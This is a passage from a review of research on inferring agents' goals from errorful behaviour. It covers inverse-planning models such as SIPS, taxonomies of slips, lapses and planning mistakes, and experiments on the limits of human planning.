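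The oracle version was more accurate than SIPS in all four domains by this stage, but SIPS was more accurate earlier in some of them. A quarter of the way through the gem puzzles, SIPS ranked the true goal first in 74% of cases, compared with 44% for the oracle version. The cost-comparison method did better still, beating SIPS on inefficient paths in every domain at the three-quarter mark, although it needed up to 30 times as much computation per step.

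These results support SIPS as a fast method that works in large domains, but they provide little evidence about how it handles failure. The researchers point out that most of the domains don't allow irreversible failures. They also ran these tests without rejuvenation because it was slow and hard to tune, although they say that inferring goals from highly inefficient or failed plans generally requires it.

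### The assumed planner

SIPS interprets the inefficient paths in these tests using the same agent model and settings that generated them. One reviewer of the paper by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues called this circular, comparing it to generating data from a statistical model, fitting that model to the data and concluding that it is exactly what the problem needs. Another reviewer doubted that real agents plan this way. An agent might, for example, have only enough memory to keep a few possibilities in mind, and people's heuristics may be quite unlike those in planning software.

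Reviewers also questioned details of the agent model. One asked what the "failures" in the negative binomial distribution represented, and suspected that random choices could send the modified A* search into endless loops. Another pointed out that an agent that estimates the value of each state well enough can plan optimally one step at a time, so a short search doesn't necessarily mean bad planning.

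In response, the researchers tested SIPS on agents that did not match the observer's assumptions, including five people who each played through 30 problems. The table shows how often SIPS ranked the true goal first at the three-quarter mark.

| Agent | Doors, Keys & Gems | Block Words |
|---|---|---|
| Same model and settings as the observer's | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Gives up sooner ($q$ of 0.8) | 0.53 | 0.70 |
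| Boltzmann-rational | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Optimal | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Human | 0.79 | 0.73 |

Guessing would score 0.33 in the gem puzzles and 0.20 in Block Words, so SIPS still inferred a lot about the goals of agents it did not model correctly. Some of the drop in score comes from the agents' behaviour rather than from SIPS's incorrect model of them, since any observer would find it harder to infer the goal of a planner that gives up quickly.

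The observer's assumption about the agents' heuristic mattered more. In Block Words, agents used a heuristic that roughly estimates the work left to do. The observer ranked the true goal first in 77% of cases when it assumed the same heuristic, but in only 33% when it assumed that agents just count the unfinished parts of the goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues left open whether observers need a good model of other people's heuristics.

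The human results are encouraging, but they don't show that SIPS can infer goals from people's failures. One reviewer asked whether the participants had made mistakes and backtracked or planned almost perfectly in such simple domains. The paper doesn't answer this. According to its supplement, the program recorded a sequence of actions once the participant had reached the goal, and participants could abandon a problem if the goal became impossible. The data may therefore contain few failures or none.

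The area chair recommended accepting the paper by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues on the condition that it acknowledge misspecification as a limitation. The published version discusses misspecification alongside the robustness tests and concludes that the agent model is a reasonable approximation. Its limitations section instead covers the short lists of possible goals, the lack of subgoals, and the use of test domains where actions always have predictable results. Replanning lets the agent cope with some surprises, but none of the tests included any. The observer also has to be told the typical size of the search budget, and inferring that from behaviour is a separate problem.

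### Goals without a list

In everyday life, nobody gives the observer a list of possible goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) extended SIPS to a version of Block Words in which the goal could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell. Depending on the blocks, there were between 145 and 807 possible words.

Their program thinks of goals by completing what the agent has already built. If the agent puts an I on top of an N and a K, a simple model of letter sequences may suggest "pink". The program then uses inverse planning to check the suggestion against the agent's actions. If the agent next puts a T on top of the P, "pink" becomes much less likely, since an agent spelling that word would have no reason to bury a letter it needs. The initial weight of a new guess is

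$$w = \frac{P(g, \pi_{1:t}, s_{0:t}, a_{1:t})}{Q(g \mid s_t, a_t)}$$

The numerator is the joint probability of the goal $g$, the agent's policies π, the states $s$ and the actions $a$. The denominator $Q$ is the probability that the program would suggest this goal after the latest action. Dividing by $Q$ keeps a goal from gaining weight just because the program is likely to suggest it.

The researchers asked 100 people to guess words in 16 scenarios, with each person seeing eight. Participants could add or remove guesses whenever the video paused, and they earned more for correct answers if they had fewer wrong ones. The researchers measured how much people's guesses overlapped with those of three programs: the new one, one that only completed partial words, and one that considered every possible word from the start. An overlap of 1 is a perfect match.

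The new program scored between 0.33 and 0.36, depending on the number of particles, and did best with only two. A program that considered every word scored 0.31, and one that used completion alone scored between 0.30 and 0.32. These differences are small, and all the programs scored below 0.44, the overlap between two halves of the participants.

In one scenario, the agent put an M on top of an F. This made "make" and "fake" less likely than "take", and people adjusted their guesses accordingly, but the completion program did not. In another, the first few moves misleadingly suggested "atom" or "custom". People kept guessing these words for too long, and so did the new program when it had only two particles. An observer that considers every word has no reason to get stuck in this way. So a model of goal inference may need to include the observer's limits as well as the agent's.

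*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) applies a similar cycle of suggesting and checking to robots that learn from demonstrations. A vision-language model, which can interpret images and write code, uses one to three demonstrations to generate possible goals as short Python programs, such as one that puts utensils in a pot in order of size. A planner scores each program by how rational the demonstration would have been if that were the goal, and the vision-language model uses the scores to revise the programs. To test whether a detour was deliberate, the planner also generates other ways of reaching the goal. If one of these is more direct, the detour probably had a purpose of its own.

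In tests that included a real robot arm, this raised the success rate in new scenes by 34 percentage points after one demonstration and 28 points after three, compared with a vision-language model and planner without the scoring. The method can infer the goal from a clumsy demonstration that succeeds, but it gives zero likelihood to any goal the demonstration does not achieve. A failed attempt therefore rules out the true goal, as it does in Ramírez and Geffner's method.

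### The return to action noise

Most of the later models explain the agent's errors as noise in its actions, and if they limit search at all, they do so to save the observer work. In the open-ended version of Block Words, the agent searches for up to 100 steps to estimate how efficiently each action would lead to its goal, then uses the Boltzmann formula to choose an action based on those estimates. Its mistakes can come from a poor estimate or a noisy choice. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues varied the settings, the model matched people's guesses better with larger search budgets, and slightly worse with the better-informed A* search than with a simple search outwards in all directions. They suggest that people may not picture the details of another person's search when there are many possible goals.

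*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that infers a user's goal from both actions and instructions. Its model of the user has almost no planning limit. For the gem puzzles, the model can explore up to 262,144 states from each neighbouring position, compared with an average of 38 in the original SIPS. The assistant also considers every goal on a fixed list instead of sampling particles.

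*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) drops the limit on planning. Its observer model infers an agent's beliefs, preferences and costs as well as its goals, and calculates the true shortest path for each combination before applying the Boltzmann formula. A language model writes the rules of the environment from the instructions that participants read. In one puzzle, people thought gem B was the most likely goal, but they rated gems A and B about equally when the instructions said that one key could open several doors, and the model's ratings changed in the same way.

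Across five versions of the gem puzzles, the model's correlations with people's judgements ranged from 0.74 to 0.79, about as high as the correlations between one half of the participants and the other. This is a strong result for a model with no limits on planning. The Boltzmann model's correlation in the 2020 pilot was much lower, at 0.51, but the pilot used different puzzles and deliberately included many detours and failures. If an agent seeking the red gem wastes its last key, this model too would rule out the true goal, because no path to the gem remains.

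Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning*, studied a game in which players look for treasure and can either explore for themselves or spend a turn watching another character. Their model of the player uses a particle filter derived from SIPS to infer what the other character wants and knows, but assumes that the character plans almost optimally and chooses its actions with Boltzmann noise. The model's predictions of how long people would watch correlated with how long they did watch at 0.90 to 0.95 across four experiments. In most of these experiments the characters were experts who knew where to go, so the players had little bad planning to interpret.

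Action noise has a practical advantage that may explain its return. In the original SIPS, an agent follows its plan exactly, so the observer has to guess a plan that matches the agent's movements almost step for step. If none of the observer's particles contains such a plan, it can lose track of the true goal. The Boltzmann formula gives some probability to every available action with a finite estimated cost, so the observer can score a goal without guessing the exact plan.

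## Can an observer tell a slip from a bad plan or a confused goal?

The Boltzmann formula explains every error as a noisy choice of action, and the original SIPS explains every error as a result of limited planning. People make both kinds of error, and can also be confused about their goals. Psychologists sorted human errors into types long before anyone tried to build those types into a model of goal inference.

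### Slips, lapses and planning mistakes

Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, analysed about 1,000 errors, from mishaps in the kitchen to mistakes by pilots. He defined a slip as an action that was not what the person intended, and grouped slips by where they began:

- Some begin when a person forms an intention, because the person misreads the situation or has only a vague description of the action in mind. One person threw a dirty shirt into the toilet instead of the laundry basket, which had a similar shape but was in another room.
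- Some begin when a habit or an association sets off the wrong actions, or when part of the right sequence fades from memory. One person stood staring into the refrigerator, wondering why he was there.
- Some are a matter of timing. A runner who was counting steps meant to greet a passing woman, but when she said "Good morning" first, the runner replied "Thirty-three".

Norman set aside errors in choosing goals, making decisions and solving problems, but the psychologist James Reason covered these as well. In his 1990 definitions, given in the University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement*, slips and lapses are failures in carrying out or remembering a sequence of actions, whether or not the plan was good, while mistakes are failures of judgement. According to *What do family physicians consider an error*, Reason linked slips to attention and to actions others can observe,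 and lapses to memory, which is more internal.

Reason later turned the classification into a series of questions, in a chapter called *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*. Did the person intend to act at all? If so, did the actions go as planned? If they didn't, the error was a slip or a lapse. If they did, but failed to bring about the result the person wanted, it was probably a mistake in the plan. He gives examples from medicine:

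- Slip: a physician writes a prescription for 5 milligrams instead of 0.5.
- Lapse: a nurse gives a patient a dose late.
- Planning mistake: a junior doctor doesn't adjust the dose of an antibiotic for a patient with kidney disease, because the doctor doesn't know that such patients need a different dose.

An onlooker can't answer Reason's second question just by watching, because the answer depends on the plan. A doctor who knew about the adjustment but forgot to make it would write the same prescription as one who had never heard of it. Researchers who classify errors run into this problem too. *Prescribing errors by junior doctors* sorted errors into Reason's types and found that some fitted more than one. Norman had similar trouble classifying the error of a man who picked up a ringing telephone and bellowed "Come in". The man may have misread the situation, or a habit may have taken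 over.

The case of the woman who left her keys behind is just as hard to classify. She made a planning mistake if she never thought about the keys, but had a lapse if she meant to take them and forgot. Alanqary and colleagues treat this kind of error as a failure to plan ahead, although other models represent forgetting separately.

### The shopping list and the detective

A well-known source in philosophy for the idea of an error in performance is Anscombe (1957). *Intention* describes a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and he wouldn't fix it by changing the list. But if the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's record, which he should correct.

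An observer who wants to infer a goal starts with only the detective's record of what the man bought. Even an accurate record doesn't show whether he wanted margarine or picked up the wrong tub. He may also have bought exactly what was on a list that was wrong for the cake he wanted to bake. The observer could spot the wrong tub by comparing the shopping with the list, but would need to know about the cake to spot the wrong list.

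Anscombe also described someone who says "Now I press Button A" while pressing Button B. Frost (2012), in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, argues that such an error doesn't have to come from a false belief, since a person can know exactly where the button is and still miss it through clumsiness. Humberstone, by contrast, attributed all mistakes in performance to false beliefs. If he is right, an observer can explain any slip by working out what the agent wrongly believed. On Anscombe and Frost's view, the observer also has to allow for slips caused by clumsiness alone.

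In another of Anscombe's examples, a man tries to buy shark tackle in Oxford, where no shop sells it. She would not call his failure a mistake in performance, because nothing he did in the shops could have got him the tackle.

### Why the kind of error matters

The kind of error affects what the agent is likely to do next and what would help it. The table gives examples for an agent stacking lettered blocks to spell "pear" from top to bottom.

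| Error | Example | Likely next actions | Useful correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Drops the A in the wrong place | Picks it up and carries on | Often none |
| Lapse | Forgets to add the E | Carries on as if the E were there | A reminder |
| Planning mistake | Buries the A under other blocks | Carries on until it needs the A, then takes the stack apart | A warning before the stack gets higher |
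| Goal confusion | Builds "paer" | Finishes the word and may stop there | The correct spelling |

An observer who mistakes a bad plan for a slip will expect the agent to recover straight away, and may wait too long to warn it. An observer who mistakes a slip for a bad plan may explain something the agent already knows.

Some kinds of error are also easier to see than others. Reason, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, describes mistakes as much harder to detect than slips and lapses, partly because people often can't tell what the ideal plan would have been. Norman notes that when someone forgets both an action and the intention behind it, there is little to alert an onlooker. This may make the most common errors among the hardest to observe, because Reason expected omissions to be the most common type. A person can leave out a step while planning it, remembering it, carrying it out or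 checking it.

### Three kinds of error in one model

Alanqary and colleagues kept the limited planner from SIPS and added two other sources of error, slips and goal confusion.

At each step, the agent slips with probability $\varepsilon_a$ and picks one of the other available actions at random. If $n$ actions are available in state $s_t$, the probability of action $a_t$ under plan $p_t$ is

$$P(a_t \mid s_t, p_t) = \begin{cases} 1-\varepsilon_a & \text{if } a_t \text{ is the planned action} \\[4pt] \dfrac{\varepsilon_a}{n-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

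A disastrous slip is as likely as a harmless one, whereas the Boltzmann formula makes worse actions less likely. After a slip, the agent is usually not where it planned to be, so it searches again from its new position.

The model represents goal confusion by giving the agent an original goal, $g_0$, and a current goal, $g_t$, which may differ. At each step, with probability $\varepsilon_g$, the agent switches from its original goal to a similar one, or back again if it is already confused. When the goal is to spell a word, the similar goal is the same letters in a random order, such as "paer" for "pear". The observer tries to infer the original goal, so an agent spelling "paer" still counts as wanting "pear". The researchers left goal confusion out of the gem puzzles, where the goals are simple.

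In the word-spelling task, the model matched people's judgements best when $\varepsilon_g$ was 0.2. At that rate, an agent that starts with the right word in mind has a 46% chance of being confused five steps later, which makes it a very poor speller. The researchers tried only two values, 0.1 and 0.2, and one of their four groups of videos consisted of misspellings. The setting therefore probably reflects the videos more than how often people expect others to misspell words.

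### One step or six

Alanqary and colleagues use forgotten keys to explain how an observer might tell a slip from a planning mistake. If someone takes one step out of the house and turns back for her keys, the step may have been a slip. If she gets all the way to the bus stop first, she probably made a planning mistake.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a slip has a probability of 0.05 at each step, and she forms a plan that leaves out the keys with a probability of 0.02. If she had planned to fetch the keys first, every step away from them was a separate slip. If her plan left them out, she made a single mistake and then walked as she intended. Treating intended steps as certain, the odds of slips against a faulty plan after $n$ steps are

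$$\frac{P(\text{slips} \mid n \text{ steps})}{P(\text{faulty plan} \mid n \text{ steps})} = \frac{0.05^{\,n}}{0.02}$$

After one wrong step, the odds are 5 to 2 in favor of a slip, a probability of 71%. After two wrong steps, the probability of slips falls to 11%. After six, a faulty plan is more than a million times as likely as six slips in a row.

The point at which she turns back is also evidence. Someone who stepped out by accident should return to her plan immediately, whereas someone whose plan left out the keys has to think of them first. Suppose that, if her plan left out the keys, she has a one-in-ten chance of thinking of them after each step. If she turns back after one step, the probability of a slip rises from 71% to 96%. If she turns back after two, it falls to 58%, so the observer can hardly tell. If she turns back after six, the odds still favour a faulty plan by about 76,000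 to one.

These figures are calculated as if each step were a new chance to slip, but many of the slips Norman collected don't happen that way. In what he calls a capture error, a familiar habit takes over from the actions a person intended. His example is a driver going home from the university who means to stop at the fish store, which is on almost the same route. If he misses the turn to the store, habit takes over and he drives home, making one slip and then several turns that are correct for the usual route.

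Similarly, the woman may have planned to pick up her keys in the hall, only for the habit of walking straight out of the door to take over. Her six steps rule out six separate slips, but a single slip into that habit could have set off the whole walk, in which case the odds stay at 5 to 2 in favour of a slip however far she goes. The model by Alanqary and colleagues can't represent this kind of error because it draws each slip at random. An observer using the model would probably also misjudge the driver's goal, because his route is the one an efficient agent would take to go home.

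### The two experiments

Alanqary and colleagues tested their model on the gem puzzles and on Block Words. For the first experiment, they recruited 20 US adults online and excluded two who failed the comprehension checks or guessed indiscriminately. Each participant watched videos of 16 paths through the gem puzzles. Some paths were efficient. In others, the agent took a few false steps and corrected them, doubled back for a key it had overlooked, or used up its keys and could never reach its gem. Whenever a video paused, participants chose the gem or gems they thought most likely to be the goal, and earned more for putting more probability on the right one.

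The full model's judgements correlated with people's average judgements at 0.87. The researchers then removed one type of error at a time from the model. Without limited planning, the model did much worse on both kinds of planning mistake. Without slips, it did much worse on the paths with false steps. On those paths, though, the full model did slightly worse than the models that had only action noise.

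The Boltzmann model matched people's judgements best at β = 0.125, the lowest value the researchers tried. At that setting, an action that wastes two steps is still 78% as likely as the best action, which means the model treats the agents as behaving almost at random.

The second experiment used Block Words. The researchers recruited 32 people and excluded five for similar reasons, leaving 27. Each person watched ten of the 16 videos, with at least two from each of four groups: efficient building, misspellings, planning mistakes and slips. In the planning mistakes, the agent stacked a block on top of others it would need later. In the slips, it dropped a block in the wrong place or picked up the one next to the block it wanted. The full model's correlation with people's judgements was 0.86.

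In one video, the agent built "paer", then took it apart and built "pear". People recognised "pear" as the goal as soon as all four letters were in the stack, and didn't change their minds when the agent corrected the spelling. The Boltzmann model favoured words like "reap", treating the misspelling as progress towards a closer word. An agent can turn "paer" into "reap" in four moves by reversing the stack, but turning it into "pear" takes six because the agent has to clear everything off the R and start again. In an earlier version of the study by Alanqary and colleagues, an agent spelled "cower" as "cwoer", and the Boltzmann model rated "cower" and "power" equally likely until the agent had finished correcting the word.

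Removing goal confusion made the model worse at matching people on the misspelled words. Removing slips gave the worst results in every group of videos. The evidence for limited planning was weaker. Removing limited planning lowered the overall correlation, but some of the simpler models did slightly better than the full model on the videos with planning mistakes. Those mistakes were the brief ones that the Boltzmann model also handled well. As in the keys example, one or two steps are often too few to tell whether the plan was at fault.

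The researchers chose each model's settings to fit the same judgements they then compared it with, which tends to make a model with more adjustable settings look better than it is. To check for this, they compared results across all the settings they had tried, and the full model still did better in most cases. They also designed the videos around the three kinds of error in the model, so the experiments show that it handles these errors much as people do, but they can't show how people interpret other kinds, such as capture errors.

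### Recognising the goal but not the error

Alanqary and colleagues conclude that people intuitively distinguish between mistaken goals, plans and actions. But participants only chose a goal in the main task. The researchers asked about errors separately, after each of the last two videos each person saw. Everyone answered correctly when there was no mistake. When there was one, people noticed it 81% of the time in the gem puzzles and 70% of the time in Block Words. They identified slips accurately only 20% of the time.

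The 20% figure rests on few answers, since each person answered questions about only two videos and only some of those contained slips. In Block Words, some people also noticed a mistake but couldn't describe it because they didn't remember it well enough. Even so, these answers are the study's only direct test of whether people can tell one kind of error from another, and they give little evidence that people can do so reliably.

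Good goal inference doesn't require an observer to identify the error. If $e$ stands for a possible explanation of what went wrong, including the possibility that nothing did, the probability of a goal is

$$P(g \mid a) \propto P(g) \sum_{e} P(e \mid g)\, P(a \mid g, e)$$

The observer can infer the goal by adding up the probabilities of the explanations that fit it, without choosing between them. After the woman's first step out of the door, a slip may be 71% likely and a faulty plan 29% likely, but both explanations fit someone who is going out and needs her keys. The researchers similarly suggest, based on the 20% figure, that people can infer a goal accurately without consciously recognising the mistake.

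Participants may also have understood the misspelled words without thinking about the agent's state of mind. "Paer" begins and ends with the same letters as "pear", so picking the most similar-looking word would give the right answer. The experiment doesn't separate this strategy from an inference about goal confusion.

Observers may also decide that nothing went wrong. Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about 'irrational' actions*, found that when people can't explain intentional movements, they see the movements themselves as the goal. Dance and ritual are examples. Someone who walks in a circle and ends up where she started may have forgotten what she went out for, or she may have wanted to walk in a circle. The model by Alanqary and colleagues can't infer the second goal, because it chooses from a fixed list of gems or words.

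### How children explain mistakes

To work out what kind of mistake someone made, an observer first needs to know whether the movement was an action at all. Infants imitate intended acts more readily than accidental ones, and by three or four children can describe the difference. Schult and Wellman (1997), in *Explaining human movements and actions*, asked four-year-olds to explain why characters in stories moved as they did. Some characters did what they intended, some made mistakes, and others moved because of a physical force such as gravity or a biological process such as a reflex.

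The children explained the intended actions and the mistakes by what the character wanted or thought, and the other movements by physical and biological causes. Two further studies included three-year-olds and a wider range of movements, and children of both ages again explained the different types differently. So young children look for the reason behind a mistake, as an observer does in inverse planning, rather than treating it as something that merely happens to a person's body. But the studies grouped all mistakes together, so they don't show whether children can tell a slip from a bad plan.

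Pillow and Lovett (1998), in *He Forgot*, looked more closely at what children think causes a mistake. They used dolls to act out eight stories for children aged four and five and for 12 college students. They excluded four children who had trouble following the stories, which left 55. In each story, a doll wanted an object and went to look for it in the wrong container. Just before the doll opened the container, the researchers stopped and asked why it was looking there.

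The reason varied between stories. In some, the doll was at school when another character hid or moved the object, or was wearing headphones and couldn't hear where it was. In others, the doll was playing a silent video game while another character told it the location. In the rest, the doll had put the object away itself that morning and came back after a day at school. By the age of five, children changed their explanations to fit the story, saying in some cases that the doll hadn't seen or heard, and in others that it had forgotten or wasn't paying attention.

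The doll made the same kind of movement towards the wrong container every time. The children could tell forgetting from not hearing because they had watched what happened before the search. An observer who saw only the search would know that the doll had made a mistake, and might well guess what it was looking for, but could not tell whether it had forgotten or not heard.

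## What limits do human planners actually have?

An observer that models a limited planner has to assume particular limits. In SIPS, the agent explores 38 states on average before it acts, a figure that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues judged reasonable but did not measure. Experiments on human planning show which possibilities people consider, how far ahead they look and what they leave out, but not whether ordinary observers know about these limits.

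### When to stop thinking

Much of this research uses resource-rational analysis, which explains behaviour as the best use of limited cognitive resources. *A resource-rational analysis of human planning* describes it as an extension of rational analysis that also takes into account which mental operations people can perform, how long they take and how much they cost. Planning then becomes a series of decisions about thinking. At each point, a planner can work out one more consequence or stop and act on the best plan so far. If each computation costs λ (lambda), a good planner thinks in the way that maximises

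$$E\left[\max_{p} V(b_N, p) - \lambda N\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of computations, $b_N$ is what the planner knows after them, and $V(b_N, p)$ is the value it then expects from plan $p$.

The following numbers are invented. The woman can walk to the bus stop by road in 10 minutes or through a park in 6. If the park gate is locked, she has to turn back, and the whole trip takes 16 minutes. She could try to remember the opening hours, but she considers that effort equal to half a minute of walking.

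Suppose the gate is open on half of all mornings. The park then takes 11 minutes on average, so without thinking she would go by road. If she remembers the hours, she can take the park when it is open and the road when it isn't, which averages 8 minutes. Remembering takes half a minute and saves two, so it is worth it.

If the gate is open on only one morning in ten, thinking brings the average down from 10 minutes to 9.6. That saving is too small to justify the thinking, so she should just take the road. On one morning in ten she will walk past an open short cut. An onlooker who knows that the gate is open may conclude that she is careless or isn't going to the bus stop, although she had good reason not to think about the short cut.

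A planner also has to consider the computations that could follow the next one. Suppose the park has two gates, each open on half of all mornings, and she needs both. Knowing that one is open wouldn't change her choice, because the park would still take 11 minutes on average, so if she considered only the first computation, she wouldn't start. But if she thinks about the second gate whenever the first is open, her average walk falls from 10 minutes to 9, and the thinking takes three-quarters of a minute on average.

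### Neglected branches

In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) tested whether people stop considering a course of action once it leads to a large loss. They trained 46 volunteers to move between six boxes using two keys. Each move won or lost money, and the volunteers had to choose sequences of two to eight moves that earned as much as possible. Some moves brought a large loss but made it possible to win 140 pence afterwards.

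The large loss was 70, 100 or 140 pence, depending on the group. In the 140-pence group, there was always an equally good sequence that avoided it. In the other two groups, the best sequence sometimes went through the loss, so people who refused to consider what came after it earned less.

A model that looked ahead to the end of every sequence matched 77% of participants' choices. A second version could stop looking ahead after any move, with one probability after a large loss and another after any other move. It also favored boxes that had paid well in the past. This version matched 91% of choices.

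If γ is the probability of stopping after a large loss, a 70-pence loss followed by a 140-pence win seems to be worth

$$-70 + (1-\gamma) \times 140$$

The sequence earns 70 pence, but it looks like a loss to anyone who stops looking ahead more than half the time. An observer who assumed people had looked at the whole sequence would conclude that they didn't want the 140 pence.

Forty of the 46 participants had a higher estimated probability of stopping after a large loss than after other moves. Participants also disliked losses, giving large losses about 1.4 times the weight of large gains, but this did not fully explain the difference, because the model still fitted better when it included extra stopping after large losses.

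Ignoring bad-looking branches, called pruning, can save a lot of effort. In one three-move problem, it nearly halves the number of possibilities to consider and still leads to one of the two best sequences. But the three groups pruned about equally, even though doing so cost two of them money. Huys and colleagues conclude that people prune by reflex, without working out whether it helps in the task. This counts against the idea that people always make the best use of their limited resources.

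Huys and colleagues had to infer what people were thinking from the moves they made. In *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, a review of the field, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026) call this a core challenge, because nobody can observe planning directly. Researchers can get around this by making people click for the information they need. In one such task, participants chose three moves to guide a cartoon spider through a web and collect as many points as possible. Each stop added or subtracted 5 or 10 points, but participants had to click on it to see its value. A three-second wait after each click represented the effort of thinking.

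In the first experiment, 95 people earned on average 0.92 points less per round than they could have with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 points more than they would have by clicking at random. They chose a stop on the path that looked best so far 81.5% of the time. Like an ideal planner, they tended to quit when one path was well ahead of the next best, but were less sensitive to the gap than they should have been.

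These planners neglect branches because they have already found something good, so they miss a better path if it starts with a stop they never clicked on. They aren't always short-sighted, though. In a version of the task where the largest gains and losses were at the ends of the paths and participants could click anywhere, they usually looked at the ends first. But they had practised with immediate feedback, and the values they found stayed on the screen. People probably plan less well when they have to rely on memory.

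### Looking further ahead with practice

van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, studied a board game that is too large for anyone to search completely. Two players take turns to place pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. The researchers' model gives each position a quick score by counting useful patterns of pieces. It then searches the most promising continuations and prunes those with low scores. Before each move, it also ignores some patterns at random, which the researchers interpret as lapses of attention.

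The researchers fitted the model separately to each of 40 people playing against one another. It correctly predicted 40.8% of the moves held out from fitting, a high rate given how many squares are usually free.

In another experiment, 30 people played five sessions. Their estimated planning depth, the length of the best line of play in the model's search, rose by about a quarter of a move per session. They also overlooked fewer patterns, and their playing strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. The researchers attributed 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to better attention. Data from 1,000 users of a mobile app showed the same two trends.

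According to the model, people planned four to six moves ahead, but that estimate is probably too high. Players reported looking less far ahead, and the estimate fell when the researchers let the model stop once more searching was unlikely to change its choice. The researchers also suggest that only the first few moves of a plan are definite.

The model predicts that a player may fail to block an opponent either because the threat is too many moves away or because they overlooked a pattern already on the board, and the two mistakes can look the same to an observer. More time doesn't necessarily prevent either mistake. When 30 people played with limits of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, they searched deeper with more time but played no better. According to the model, this is because they also overlooked more patterns.

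### Ignored obstacles

A person can also search thoroughly but start from an incomplete picture of the situation. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, call this simplified picture a construal. They give the example of someone who pulls a coffee table across a living room and falls over the couch, because the couch was not part of the construal. The value of a construal $c$ is

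$$\text{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - |c|$$

where $\pi_c$ is the best plan according to the construal, $U(\pi_c)$ is how well that plan works in the real room, and $|c|$ is the number of cause-and-effect relationships included, such as bumping into the couch. If ignoring the couch wastes two steps on one trip in four, it costs half a step on average. Including it costs one unit, so if a unit is worth one step, the best construal leaves it out and the person sometimes trips.

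The woman who forgot her keys may have made this kind of mistake. Her plan would have worked if nothing had needed unlocking. The agent in the gem puzzles whose heuristic ignores doors is similar, except that it can still discover the doors by searching further.

Ho and colleagues asked 161 people to move a dot through 12 mazes, each with seven obstacles. After each maze, participants rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They mostly reported noticing the obstacles that the best construal would include. The same was true when participants saw the obstacles only before they started moving, and so had to plan the whole route in advance.

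The researchers tested whether people just notice whatever is close to their route, using mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best route but important for choosing it. Afterwards, 78 people saw two possible positions and chose which one had contained an obstacle. The researchers compared the construal model with ten other predictors, including ones based on search and on how the maze looked. Leaving out the construal model worsened the fit the most.

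The evidence is indirect, because participants reported what they remembered rather than what they were using as they planned. Ho and colleagues also leave open how people find a good construal. Seven obstacles allow 128 possible construals, and making a plan for each would take far more work than planning once with all seven obstacles included.

da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026), in *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, suggest that visual attention does part of the work. They reanalysed Ho and colleagues' data and ran a new experiment with eye tracking. People were more aware of an obstacle if they were also aware of its closest neighbours, even after the researchers allowed for how relevant it was. The ideal construal does not predict this. When the important obstacles were all on one side of the maze, people's awareness came closer to the ideal,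 presumably because they could attend to that side and ignore the other. This suggests that people are more likely to miss an important obstacle if it is far from the others.

Experience also affects what planners pay attention to. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of drivers from southern California, who may have learned to pay little attention to ice. In the paper's simulation, a driver with a strong bias of this kind drives straight over two ice patches and risks hitting parked cars, although it wants to avoid a crash as much as any other driver.

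### Goals that take longer to reach

These tasks mostly involve short sequences of moves. In *Resource-rational models of human goal pursuit*, Prystawski, Mohnert and colleagues (2020) asked people to manage a farm on an alien planet for ten rounds. Participants adjusted inputs such as nutrients and pesticides to bring five measures of the farm to target levels. The measures affected one another, so a change in one round could have effects several rounds later. The score was the final distance from the targets combined with a small penalty for the inputs used, so lower was better.

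The researchers recruited 180 people and analysed data from the 111 who passed the attention checks and understood the task. They compared an optimal planner with several limited ones. The planner with limited planning looks only one round ahead. The planner with limited attention looks ahead to the end but ignores some of the links between inputs and measures. Two others have both limits. The first either notices a link or ignores it, and the second can also notice a link but underestimate it. The baselines are a planner that adjusts a few inputs at random and one that does nothing.

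| Planner | Estimated share of people it describes best | Median score | Inputs changed per round (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 1% | 4.7 | 4 |
| Limited planning | 36% | 126.7 | 4 |
| Limited attention | 27% | 94.4 | 1 |
| Both limits, links noticed or ignored | 17% | 164.6 | 0 |
| Both limits, links sometimes underestimated | 12% | 263.0 | 2 |
| Random changes | 5% | 459.9 | 1 |
| No changes | 2% | 514.8 | 0 |
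| Participants | – | 116.0 | 2 |

People did far worse than the optimal planner, in ways that fit both limits. They usually changed two inputs when it would have been better to change four, and the size of their changes varied much more from round to round than the optimal planner's did. A planner that plans only one round ahead makes large changes when it is far from the target and small ones when it is close, while the optimal planner spreads its changes evenly across rounds. An observer who assumed good planning might conclude that a participant cared about only some of the five measures, when the participant had lost track of the others.

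No single limit described everyone. People best described by limited attention had a median score of 112.0, compared with 161.6 for those best described by limited planning. In this task, simplifying the problem and looking further ahead seems to have worked better than keeping everything in mind and looking one round ahead. But the models didn't include people who plan two or three rounds ahead or who divide the task into smaller goals. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (2023) found evidence that people choose subgoals that make planning easier. Someone heading for such a subgoal may seem to be going the wrong way.

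### Can the theory explain anything at all?

If researchers can decide how much effort thinking takes after they have seen the behaviour, they can make almost any behaviour look rational. If the woman never tries to remember the park's opening hours, they can say she would rather lose two minutes than make the effort to remember. If she always tries, they can say remembering takes her almost no effort. And if effort alone doesn't explain what she does, they can add another limit.

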